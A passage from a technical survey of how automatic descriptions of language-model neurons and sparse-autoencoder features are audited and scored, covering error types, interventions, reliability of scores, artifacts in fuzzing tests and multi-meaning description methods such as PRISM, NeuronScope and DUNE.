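Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The five texts with the strongest activations all contain "2000", where the description is right. The error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a fraction $q$ of all texts do, the probability of this is

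$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of including such a text, so the faulty description could get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. It would take 693 random texts to have an even chance of finding "2001". The audit puts "2001" in half of its test sentences, so the description's precision is 0.5 and the error is obvious.

Even finding a "2001" might not lower the score by much. Suppose the sample contains five occurrences of "2000", on which the unit is equally active, and one of "2001", on which it is inactive, and the simulator guesses the same activation for all six. If the guesses and the true activations are zero on hundreds of other tokens, the correlation is about $5/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or 0.91. It would take three occurrences of "2001" to bring it below 0.8. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng,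 2025) also attributes the gap between the simulation scores and the audit's results to this kind of sampling, which favours descriptions that are too broad.

### What the descriptions left out

One of the audited neurons is a real counterpart of unit K. Its description is "days of the week", but the days it failed to fire for had no "on" before them, as in a sentence that begins with "Thursday". It also fired consistently for "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". The description therefore missed a condition and a second set of triggers. A rule such as "days and websites after 'on'" would cover most of this behaviour in any kind of text, so the neuron is not clear evidence of a rule that changes with context. The "on" may not be strictly necessary, since the examples for this description include a neuron firing for "every Wednesday evening".

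Another neuron, described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to a major turning point as to a minor one. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that had missed some of their neuron's triggers, and in at least six the missing triggers included opposites of the described concept. In most of the other cases, the neuron fired on words that were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent concept of their own. One would expect this of neurons with several meanings.

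### Swapping activations between prompts

The same audit tested whether neurons play the causal role that their descriptions suggest. It used *interchange interventions*, which copy a neuron's activation from one prompt into another. Take the base prompt "The year after 2023 is" and the source prompt "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from the source into the base should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. In general, for a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, the requirement is

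$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $a(s)$ is the neuron's activation on the source prompt, and $\tau$ picks out the answer.

Concepts in these layers are usually spread over many neurons, so Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons with similar descriptions. The concepts included numbers, verbs and locations, and together covered about 80,000 descriptions. They tested each concept with two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and used 256 pairs of prompts for each task. GPT-2 XL could already solve every prompt.

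The researchers ranked the neurons by their descriptions, by how closely their activations correlated with the relevant words, and at random, then swapped a growing share from the top of each ranking. Swapping neurons chosen by description changed the answers about as often as swapping random ones, except for numbers, where it changed them somewhat more often. Swapping neurons chosen by correlation changed the answers far more often than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. Neurons that carry these concepts therefore exist, but the descriptions identified them poorly.

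Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. A single neuron could still have a role, because others may carry the same information. A neuron could also matter for numbers in dates but not in unit conversions, and two tasks per concept would be too few to show this.

### Separate measures for separate failures

These neurons come from an old model, and much of the later work studies SAE features. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with four measures.

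*Clarity* measures whether text written to fit the description activates the unit more than ordinary text does. It compares every written passage with every ordinary one:

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2P(a_{\text{written}} > a_{\text{ordinary}}) - 1\,\big|$$

If the written passage has the higher activation in 90% of the pairs, clarity is 0.8. *Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural passages that a language model has rated for whether they contain the described concept.

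*Purity* measures how specific strong activations are to the concept. The natural passages are ranked from strongest to weakest activation. Each passage that contains the concept gets a score, which is the share of passages from the top of the ranking through that one that contain the concept. Purity is the average of these scores. If the first and third of three passages contain the concept, their scores are 1 and 2/3, so purity is 0.83.

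To measure *faithfulness*, which concerns the model's output, the researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors and record the share of the model's continuations that contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the unit set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, faithfulness is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, or zero if no setting raises the share. An increase from 10% to 28% gives a faithfulness of 0.2.

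Different errors lower different measures. One feature has the description "belt" but fires on "under someone's belt". Its clarity is low because sentences about ordinary belts do not activate it, but its responsiveness and purity are high. This description would probably have passed a test using only natural passages. Another feature fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity. When a feature has several meanings, the description captures the main one, so only purity is low. A description that is too broad lowers responsiveness and purity.

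Puri and colleagues also examined neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose descriptions had high simulation scores. Many had low purity, and average purity was even lower among the 10% with the highest simulation scores.

In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores for neurons and SAE features were:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
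| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

SAE features were more specific, but it was harder to write text that activated them. Clarity fell further, from 0.57 to 0.46, when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features, perhaps because narrower features need more exact descriptions.

A description can be right about what activates a unit and still score low on faithfulness, because what activates a unit often differs from how the unit affects the model's output. Puri and colleagues also tried descriptions based on the tokens that a feature promotes. These raised faithfulness from 0.21 to 0.29 but lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.38.

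### Text written to fit a description

Of these measures, clarity best exposes conditions missing from a description, and several later studies use a similar test. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines *generative accuracy* as the share of newly written sentences that activate a feature to more than half of its maximum activation in its top passages.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, report cases where such sentences fail to activate the feature at all. They used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. One feature of Gemma 2 9B has the description "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons gave an activation of zero, while one about libraries for the programming language Dart gave 135.5, well above the highest value on Neuronpedia, 80.6.

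GPT-5 described a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person verbs that end in "-s". The feature did not activate on "checks", "signs" or "sends", but activated strongly on a list of film titles such as "The Dog Hates Mondays". It is unclear whether the feature requires the context of a film title or just the word "Hates". Testing the capitalised word in a sentence unrelated to films would help settle this.

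He and colleagues trained their own describer, which takes a feature's direction as input, to favor descriptions whose sentences activate the feature. They compared it with other describers on 300 features per layer that they had left out of its training. The table gives the generative accuracy.

| Describer | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
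| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| Trained describer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% |

Since the features are the same in each column, much of the default descriptions' failure must be due to the describer. But even the trained describer's sentences failed about half the time. Some of these may have activated the feature, but below the threshold of half its maximum. Under a more lenient test, a description passes if five sentences written to activate the feature have a higher average activation than five neutral ones. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 63% of the default descriptions and 77% of the trained describer's passed this test.

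Tests of this kind have the opposite bias to the simulation score. If K fires on all weekday names but has the description "Tuesday", every sentence written from the description will activate it, and the test will not show that K also fires on the other six days. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour descriptions that are too narrow and should not be the only evidence. The training in *SAEExplainer* may reward narrowness for the same reason. When the researchers increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature, generative accuracy rose, but the chosen descriptions became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the output.

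### Features that are silent on similar text

A feature can also stay silent because it misses some passages similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without using descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new passages on which it fires.

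In Gemma 2 2B, the average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. In one of the largest SAEs, automatic descriptions predicted the activations of 1,347 of the tested features with a score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. People rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the quality of the passages does not explain the failures.

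No description in terms of the visible topic could account for the gaps in such a feature, although a list of exceptions might. Absorption is one known cause of these gaps, but most features had few of them. Adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because those descriptions are often too general.

Their test reveals little about the effect of distant context, because the example passages included only ten tokens on each side of the activating token. Many features did not fire on their own shortened examples. The researchers excluded any feature that failed on more than 10% of these examples, and they also excluded rare features. Together, the two rules removed 51% of the features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. An activation that disappears when earlier text is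 missing depends on context, so the excluded features may well include many whose descriptions need to state a condition about context.

### Kinds of error

The errors in these audits fall into five groups:

| Error | Example | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Web development or programming" for a feature that responds to Dart code | New text that fits the description |
| Too narrow | "Tuesday" for a unit that fires on every weekday | A search for other text that activates the unit |
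| Second meaning missed | "Small or minor changes" for a neuron that also fires on major ones | The same search, or purity |
| Condition missed | "Belt" for a feature that fires on "under someone's belt" | The same words in different surroundings |
| No causal role | "Locations" for neurons that affect answers about capitals no more than random ones do | Interventions |

Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the ways a description can be wrong about what activates a unit to two: it can be too broad or too narrow. Missing a condition makes it too broad, and missing a second meaning makes it too narrow. A description of a unit with a conditional meaning can make both errors at once. For the version of K that switches to closing brackets in code, "days of the week" is too broad because it includes day names in code, and too narrow because it leaves out the brackets.

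The line between a description that is too broad and one that misses a condition is often arbitrary. Han and colleagues studied a feature of Qwen3-4B with the description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". The description is too broad if the trigger is the whole word "can't", but it misses a condition if the trigger is the ending "'t" when it follows "can". The research group EleutherAI uses a similar example, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" is too broad, and "stop after 'don't'" is too narrow. Both features depend on context, but only on the word just before, and one rule for each could hold in every kind of text.

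### Context, the describer and the sample

No study has established how many of these errors come from context, how many from a weak describer and how many from a small or unrepresentative sample. Several comparisons vary one of these factors at a time, but none covers all three.

The choice of describer matters, as the results for Neuronpedia's features show. Puri and colleagues found the same for SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, where clarity rose from 0.39 with a small describer, Llama-3.2-1B, to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B already reached 0.54, so most of that gain came from avoiding the weakest models.

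Larger samples helped less, with clarity rising only from 0.56 to 0.60 when the describer was given 50 top passages instead of 5. But the unit fires in all top passages, so even a large number of them may include no sentence where the expected word appears and the unit doesn't fire.

Adding such examples seems to help much more. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 started from the same top passages it had used to write the baseline Neuronpedia-style descriptions. It then proposed several descriptions, wrote test sentences, observed the activations and revised. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the method revises descriptions using the same kind of test that scores them, and there were only ten features per layer. Still, both sets of descriptions came from the same model and initial passages, which suggests that missing counterexamples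 cause many errors.

The share due to context is the least certain. Huang and colleagues describe the neuron that depends on "on" but do not say how many other neurons have descriptions that leave out a condition. One of Han and colleagues' examples is a feature of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "lock" in program code but not in "He turned the lock on the door." The original description already covered this condition, since it mentioned multithreading and thread safety and gave no reason to expect the feature to fire on a door lock.

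One could separate the causes by starting with sentences that fit a description but don't activate the unit. Putting the same trigger words in other kinds of text would show whether the unit fires on them elsewhere. If it does, the description has missed a condition. Several describers could then write new descriptions, with and without the new examples. Errors that a stronger describer corrects using only the original passages would be due to the first describer, and errors that disappear only with the new examples would be due to the sample. A missed condition could produce either kind of error, so context is not strictly an alternative to the other two causes. The strongest evidence that a unit's meaning depends on context would be errors that remain until the description gives different triggers for different kinds of text.

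## Tests of the scores given to descriptions

Audits like those above are slow, so researchers rate most descriptions with automatic scores. They often use the same scores to compare SAE designs. A faulty score can hide a unit's dependence on context, or make a unit that follows one stable rule seem to depend on context.

### Detection, fuzzing and purity

The simulation score needs a predicted activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less compute, in which a language model acts as a judge and gives only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, the judge uses the description to judge whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, the test marks some of the passage's tokens, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. When the correct answer is no, the marked tokens are ones where the feature did not fire.

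Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small typically have 20 positive items and 5 negative ones, so a judge that always said yes would be right 80% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by giving both kinds of item the same weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positives answered yes} + \text{share of negatives answered no}\big)$$

A judge that labels every example positive has an accuracy of 1 on the positives and 0 on the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

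*Purity*, from Puri and colleagues' FADE, instead measures how consistently the passages with the strongest activations contain the described concept.

None of these tests has to include a trigger in an unusual setting. Suppose unit K fires on weekday names in prose but not in code. All the positive passages will then be prose, and ten random negatives will rarely include a weekday name in code. The description "Days of the week" could therefore get a perfect detection score even though it omits that K doesn't fire in code.

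### Whether a score repeats

A good score must be both *reliable* and *valid*. It is reliable if repeating the test with equally suitable materials gives about the same result, and valid if it measures how well the description fits the unit. A score can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high.

Reliability is the subject of a study by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored descriptions of SAE features in Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and varied one part of the procedure at a time:

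- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or program code from GitHub
- the random draw of ten passages from a feature's 100 strongest
- the describer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the description, in the original and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. To measure reliability, they used the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

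Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score from one condition to the next. If feature A scores 0.8 in both of two draws and feature B scores 0.2 in both, the ICC is 1. If A scores 0.8 and then 0.2 while B scores 0.2 and then 0.8, the two have no stable difference. Estimates of the ICC from real data can fall slightly below zero. In the study, values under 0.5 count as poor and values of at least 0.75 count as good.

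The results for Pythia were:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Random draw | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Describer | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |

Paraphrasing a description hardly changed its simulation score, but almost none of the differences in score between features persisted when the corpus or the sample drawn from it changed. Results for Apertus were broadly similar, although detection scores were more consistent across corpora, at 0.414. SAE design accounted for much less of the variation in scores than the choice of corpus and sample did.

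One Pythia feature had almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The descriptions were too similar to explain that range, so the cause must be something else in the test.

Some of the variation between draws may not come from the features at all. The average simulation scores were:

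| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The scores of two unrelated sets of features are unlikely to rise and fall together like this by chance. Something common to each draw, such as a random seed, probably raised or lowered all its scores. Such a shift lowers the ICC without changing which features score best. The simulation prompt also specifies one number per text, although the study describes a correlation over tokens, so these results may not apply to OpenAI's original method.

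The rankings were also unstable, which a common shift in scores cannot explain. For simulation on Pythia, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. Between corpora, the overlap was 0.68 times the chance level. Van der Ben and colleagues say this figure compares the Pile with C4, which they treat as two general web corpora, but their detailed results give it as the average over all pairs of corpora. Its confidence interval runs from 0 to 2.63. With about 190 features, two random top-ten lists share only about half a feature on average, so the measured overlap is below chance but cannot be distinguished from it.

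### When the corpus changes

Van der Ben and colleagues caution that a feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and the Pile may be specialised, so a low ICC across corpora does not necessarily mean that the score is noisy. A description of a conditional unit should score well in one kind of text and badly in another, and even a perfectly accurate score would then have a low ICC.

They still suspect noise, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, where specialisation should matter little. But the Pile also contains text from outside the web, so the two corpora are not similar enough to support this argument. A better control would compare scores on two random halves of the same corpus.

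The experiment also wrote a new description for each corpus and scored it only on that corpus. One Apertus feature received four quite different descriptions:

| Corpus | What the description covered | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles and introductions | 0.677 |
| C4 | Physical properties and processes | 0.773 |
| Wikipedia | Attributing statements or beliefs | 0.823 |
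| Code | Assembly language and its comments | 0.822 |

The study presents this as a case of stable scores. It also looks like the BERT illusion, in which the same unit gets a different convincing description from each corpus. The feature might respond to something different in each kind of text, or to one abstract property that the describer could not name. The high scores fit both explanations, because nobody tested the Wikipedia description on code.

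Different descriptions of the same feature can also fit one simple rule. The descriptions of one Pythia feature covered bacteria, diseases and, in code, computer viruses, and they scored between 0.694 and 0.881. "Viruses and infections" would roughly cover all of them.

The comparison probably misses the most specialised features, because it includes only those that fired in all four corpora (190 of 258 for Pythia). The passages were also only 32 tokens long, so the experiment could not test the effect of more distant context.

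### A high score without the description

Even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The language-model judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description or the words, scored 0.979.

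The rule works because the software cuts each positive item as a window of 17 tokens centred on the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of these items. The software marks tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 of the item's highest, so it nearly always marks the ninth. In negative items it marks randomly chosen positions, which rarely include the middle.

The number of marks also reveals which items are positive. The software marks as many tokens in each negative as are active in the average positive, but that count includes weak activations, which it leaves unmarked in the positives. Negatives therefore had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for positives. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

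Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code and infer which version had produced them. A wrong guess about the version would change only the positions of the marks in negative items. If those positions were completely random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the judges would no longer be statistically clear. The rule based on the number of marks would not be affected.

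Other test sets have different cues. Newer tests for Gemma-2-2B use windows of 127 tokens in which the peak can be anywhere, and the middle-token rule scores only 0.552 on them. But counting the marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges, in 27 tests of 12 features. EleutherAI's current software marks the same position in every negative item. In addition, the describer has already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature, which makes it harder to notice that a description is too narrow.

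A judge that relied on cues such as a mark on the middle token or the number of marks would give a high score to any description, even one that left out a condition. There is little evidence that the judges relied on the middle token. In the few items where that cue would have given the wrong answer, each of three judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 positives, whose middle token was unmarked, and rejected all 5 negatives, whose middle token was marked. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to be more accurate on features where the number of marks also predicted the answer well.

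Chen proves that any rule using only the marks would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5 if positive and negative items had the same distribution of marks. Nobody has yet built a fuzzing test in which the two distributions match.

### Predicting the text and predicting the word

Simulation scores have a related problem, because a neuron is much more active in some test passages than in others. In OpenAI's published data, the five passages in which a neuron is most active come first. For 400 of these neurons, Chen found that predicting activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so the result does not show that it used this method, but it does show that predictions can get a comparable score without identifying which words activate the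 neuron.

The correlation pools all tokens from all passages, and Chen splits it exactly into a part within texts and a part between them:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B \hat B}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

The first term measures whether the guesses pick out the right tokens within each text, and the second measures whether they pick out the right texts. $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between activations and guesses after subtracting each text's average from both, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' average activations and their average guesses. $B$ is the share of the activations' variance that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the guesses.

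This distinction is useful for a unit that depends on context. Suppose again that K fires on weekday names in prose but not in code, and that a test has two tokens from each kind of text:

| | "Tuesday" in prose | "we" in prose | "Tuesday" in code | "print" in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K's activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess from "prose" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess from "days of the week" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

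The descriptions "prose" and "days of the week" both have a correlation of 0.58 with K's activation. The correlation for "prose" comes entirely from variation between texts, and the correlation for "days of the week" comes entirely from variation within them. The pooled score therefore cannot show whether a description has missed the trigger or the condition.

To remove the position cue, Chen built new test sets for 49 GPT-2 features from ordinary web text. Each set had about five windows in which the feature fired and five random ones, all 64 tokens long, with the peak at a random position. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 on average when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. The best rule based only on position scored 0.015. A small open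 model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Real descriptions therefore carry information about their features. Jev's 0.331 included 0.285 from within texts, so Jev was mostly predicting the right words. But all the windows came from web text, so a description that picks out the right words there could still fail in code or in a long conversation.

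Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's centred windows, at 0.478 for the same features. The cue may not be the only reason, because the two sets of windows also differ in length and composition. The features' scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen did not find that the cue changed the features' ranking.

### Whether a score penalises a missing condition

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures on units in language and vision models for which they had correct or best-fitting labels of which inputs contain the concept. In the *missing labels test*, they removed half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they doubled the positive labels by adding random inputs to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. They required the score to drop by more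 than 0.001 in over 90% of cases, both for real units and for simulated ideal ones.

Only 5 of 18 measures clearly passed. The table shows how often some of them fell for real units:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

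Balanced accuracy fails because most units rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on one input in a thousand, and a description covers all of those inputs and as many others. The description is right about every input where the unit fires and 99.9% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, even though the unit doesn't fire on half the inputs the description covers. Its F1 score is 0.67. A perfect description would score 1 on both measures.

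Leaving a condition out of a description affects its score in the same way as adding extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on flying birds, for which the description "bird" is too broad. They repeated the extra labels test, taking the extra labels from broader concepts like this one instead of from random inputs, and got nearly identical results. Detection and fuzzing scored with balanced accuracy will therefore barely penalise a description for leaving out a context, unless the test inputs are chosen to include cases where the trigger appears but the unit does not fire.

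Uniform sampling fixes this in principle. On units whose correct description was already known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, correlation over uniformly sampled inputs was the best measure for telling correct descriptions from incorrect ones. It scored 0.88, where guessing scores about 0 and the maximum is 1, compared with 0.66 when half the inputs were top-activating ones. But for a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand, a uniform sample has to be very large to contain enough tokens on which the feature fires.

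### Features that account for most of the activation

A good average score can also hide poor descriptions of the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's *dominance*, which is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Each SAE's features were divided into four groups by dominance, and each group was scored separately. In the test, called DAME, a judge reads a description of a feature and ranks three passages by how strongly they should activate it. One passage comes from each third of the feature's range of activations. The score is how often the judge gets the whole order right, which would happen 17% of the time by guessing.

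In an evaluation of more than 600 SAEs, descriptions of the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, and descriptions of the other features scored 64.1%. The dominant features scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap was about five to six percentage points for the TopK design and a close variant, but was not significant for two other designs, including JumpReLU. The overall difference is small, though it persisted after matching features by how often they fired and after changing the describer and the judge.

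Dominant features may be harder to describe because they are active in many kinds of text, and one short phrase is less likely to fit them all. The matching makes frequency alone an unlikely explanation, but the experiment did not test whether context was the cause.

Ranking passages also tests whether a description predicts how strongly a unit activates, which a yes-or-no answer ignores. Zhang and Wang checked this on 80 artificial features by comparing the correct description with one that swapped the triggers of medium and strong activations. DAME rated the correct description higher for all 80 features, while scores based on whether the feature fired did so for at most 22. A yes-or-no score would therefore usually miss that a unit's strong and weak activations mean different things, as the ranges in NeuronLens suggest is true of some units.

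The same study describes *feature sharding*, which can make a feature's meaning seem to depend on context when the model's own representation does not. In feature sharding, several SAE features write nearly the same direction but fire in different settings. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in formal writing and another for colour in dialogue. The description "colour" would then fail for each feature in the other's setting, even if the model represents colour the same way in both.

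In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction at places where neither was active, both additions raised the logit of the same target word, "aim", by similar amounts, and their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Under a score based only on where features fire, these two would look unrelated, although they had almost the same effect on the model in this test.

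### Scores on untrained models

A score that reflects what a model has learned should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, descriptions of these SAEs' features received automatic scores similar to those for trained models. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators had likewise found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as easily as in those for neurons.

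A likely reason is that even an untrained model starts with the same vector for "Tuesday" wherever the word appears, and each layer adds to that vector rather than replacing it. An SAE can then learn a feature for "Tuesday", which is easy to describe and score. This feature works in every kind of text because it responds to a single word. A catalogue full of such features could have a high average score even if its descriptions of features that depend on the surrounding text were poor.

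Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from randomised models, and measuring directly how abstract the features are. The comparison would be more informative about the effect of context if it included only features that respond to the same word in some passages and not in others. An average over all features combines these with single-word features, which a random model can also have.

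## Descriptions that state their contexts, and how to score them

Few automatic methods try to write a conditional description such as "days of the week in prose, closing brackets in code". Instead of giving a single short phrase, other methods list several meanings, split the unit into parts, add what the unit promotes, or describe one activation at a time. Each has improved scores on some measure, but several of these measures favour longer descriptions whether or not the extra words are true.

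### Lists of meanings

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives every unit five descriptions. Its method, PRISM, ranks web excerpts of up to 512 tokens by the unit's average activation and takes 1,000 from the top 1%. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, placing similar texts close together, and PRISM groups the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM described it as responding to several things, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

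To score accuracy, a language model writes texts that fit a description. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than a control text does, so guessing gives 0.5. To score diversity, PRISM takes the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the five descriptions, where a low value suggests several meanings. The accuracy scores for GPT-2 XL neurons were:

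| Source of the five descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Randomly grouped text | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, while OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64. Some of this difference comes from having five attempts, because one often suits the neuron by luck. Even the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65. PRISM's descriptions beat the borrowed ones by 0.20 when comparing the best of five and by 0.13 when comparing averages. The average PRISM description was about as accurate as OpenAI's single one.

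For SAE features, the average was 0.51 in GPT-2 small, which is close to chance, and 0.43 in Gemma, which is below it. One likely reason is that PRISM ranks excerpts by average activation, and a feature that fires on only one or two tokens barely changes the average over 512 tokens.

Asking for five descriptions can also create distinctions that the unit does not make. If K fired on weekday names everywhere, its excerpts might still fall into clusters about travel, sport and court hearings. The describer could then write "days in travel plans" and "dates of hearings", and the diversity score would wrongly suggest several meanings. PRISM avoided this with a neuron for units of time, where almost all of the five descriptions mentioned time units. One of the researchers also labelled six units by hand, and the resulting diversity ratings correlated highly with the automatic ones. However, six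 units are too few to show how often the problem occurs.

PRISM's clusters may resemble contexts, since the embedding model groups excerpts by their overall content. But like any set of top passages, they include no cases where a trigger appears and the unit doesn't activate. For the conditional K, the describer would probably list weekday names and closing brackets without saying that each activates K in only one kind of text.

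*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary and adds feedback. A language model first writes down everything that the passages that activate a neuron most strongly might have in common. The system then splits this into single conditions, such as "a preposition before a place", and groups the conditions that mean the same thing. For each group, it predicts the neuron's activations from the description, compares the predictions with the real activations, and rewrites the description, up to five times. This feedback raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.517 to 0.619 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B.

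That comparison tests the full system against the same system without feedback, so it measures the effect of the rewriting, not the benefit of having several descriptions. Neurons averaged about five meanings in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma and Qwen3-4B, but these counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on how finely the first steps divide the conditions. The system pools passages from chatbot conversations and web text. Scoring the two sources separately would have been an easy first test for dependence on context.

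### Splitting the unit

Another approach is to split a unit into parts that short descriptions fit. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron according to which units in the previous layer made it fire. For each strong activation, it multiplies every upstream unit's activation by its weight to get a list of contributions. Activations with similar lists form a cluster, and each cluster becomes a *subunit* with its own share of the weights.

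Suppose K is a weighted sum of three upstream units, with weights 2, 3 and 1. The first responds to weekday names, the second to closing brackets, and the third to the start of any line. DUNE could give one subunit the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the other (0, 3, 0.5). At "Tuesday" in the middle of a line, the upstream activations are (1, 0, 0), so the subunits' values are 2 and 0. The subunits' weights add up to (2, 3, 1), so their values always add up to K, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations it reconstructs.

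Bağcı and colleagues worked mainly on image models but also tried two small language models. These are the results for layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, on scales where a perfect score is 100:

| Units | Predicting where the unit fires | Finding the odd passage out | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 62.1 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| DUNE subunits | 75.9 | 20.8 | 8.3 |
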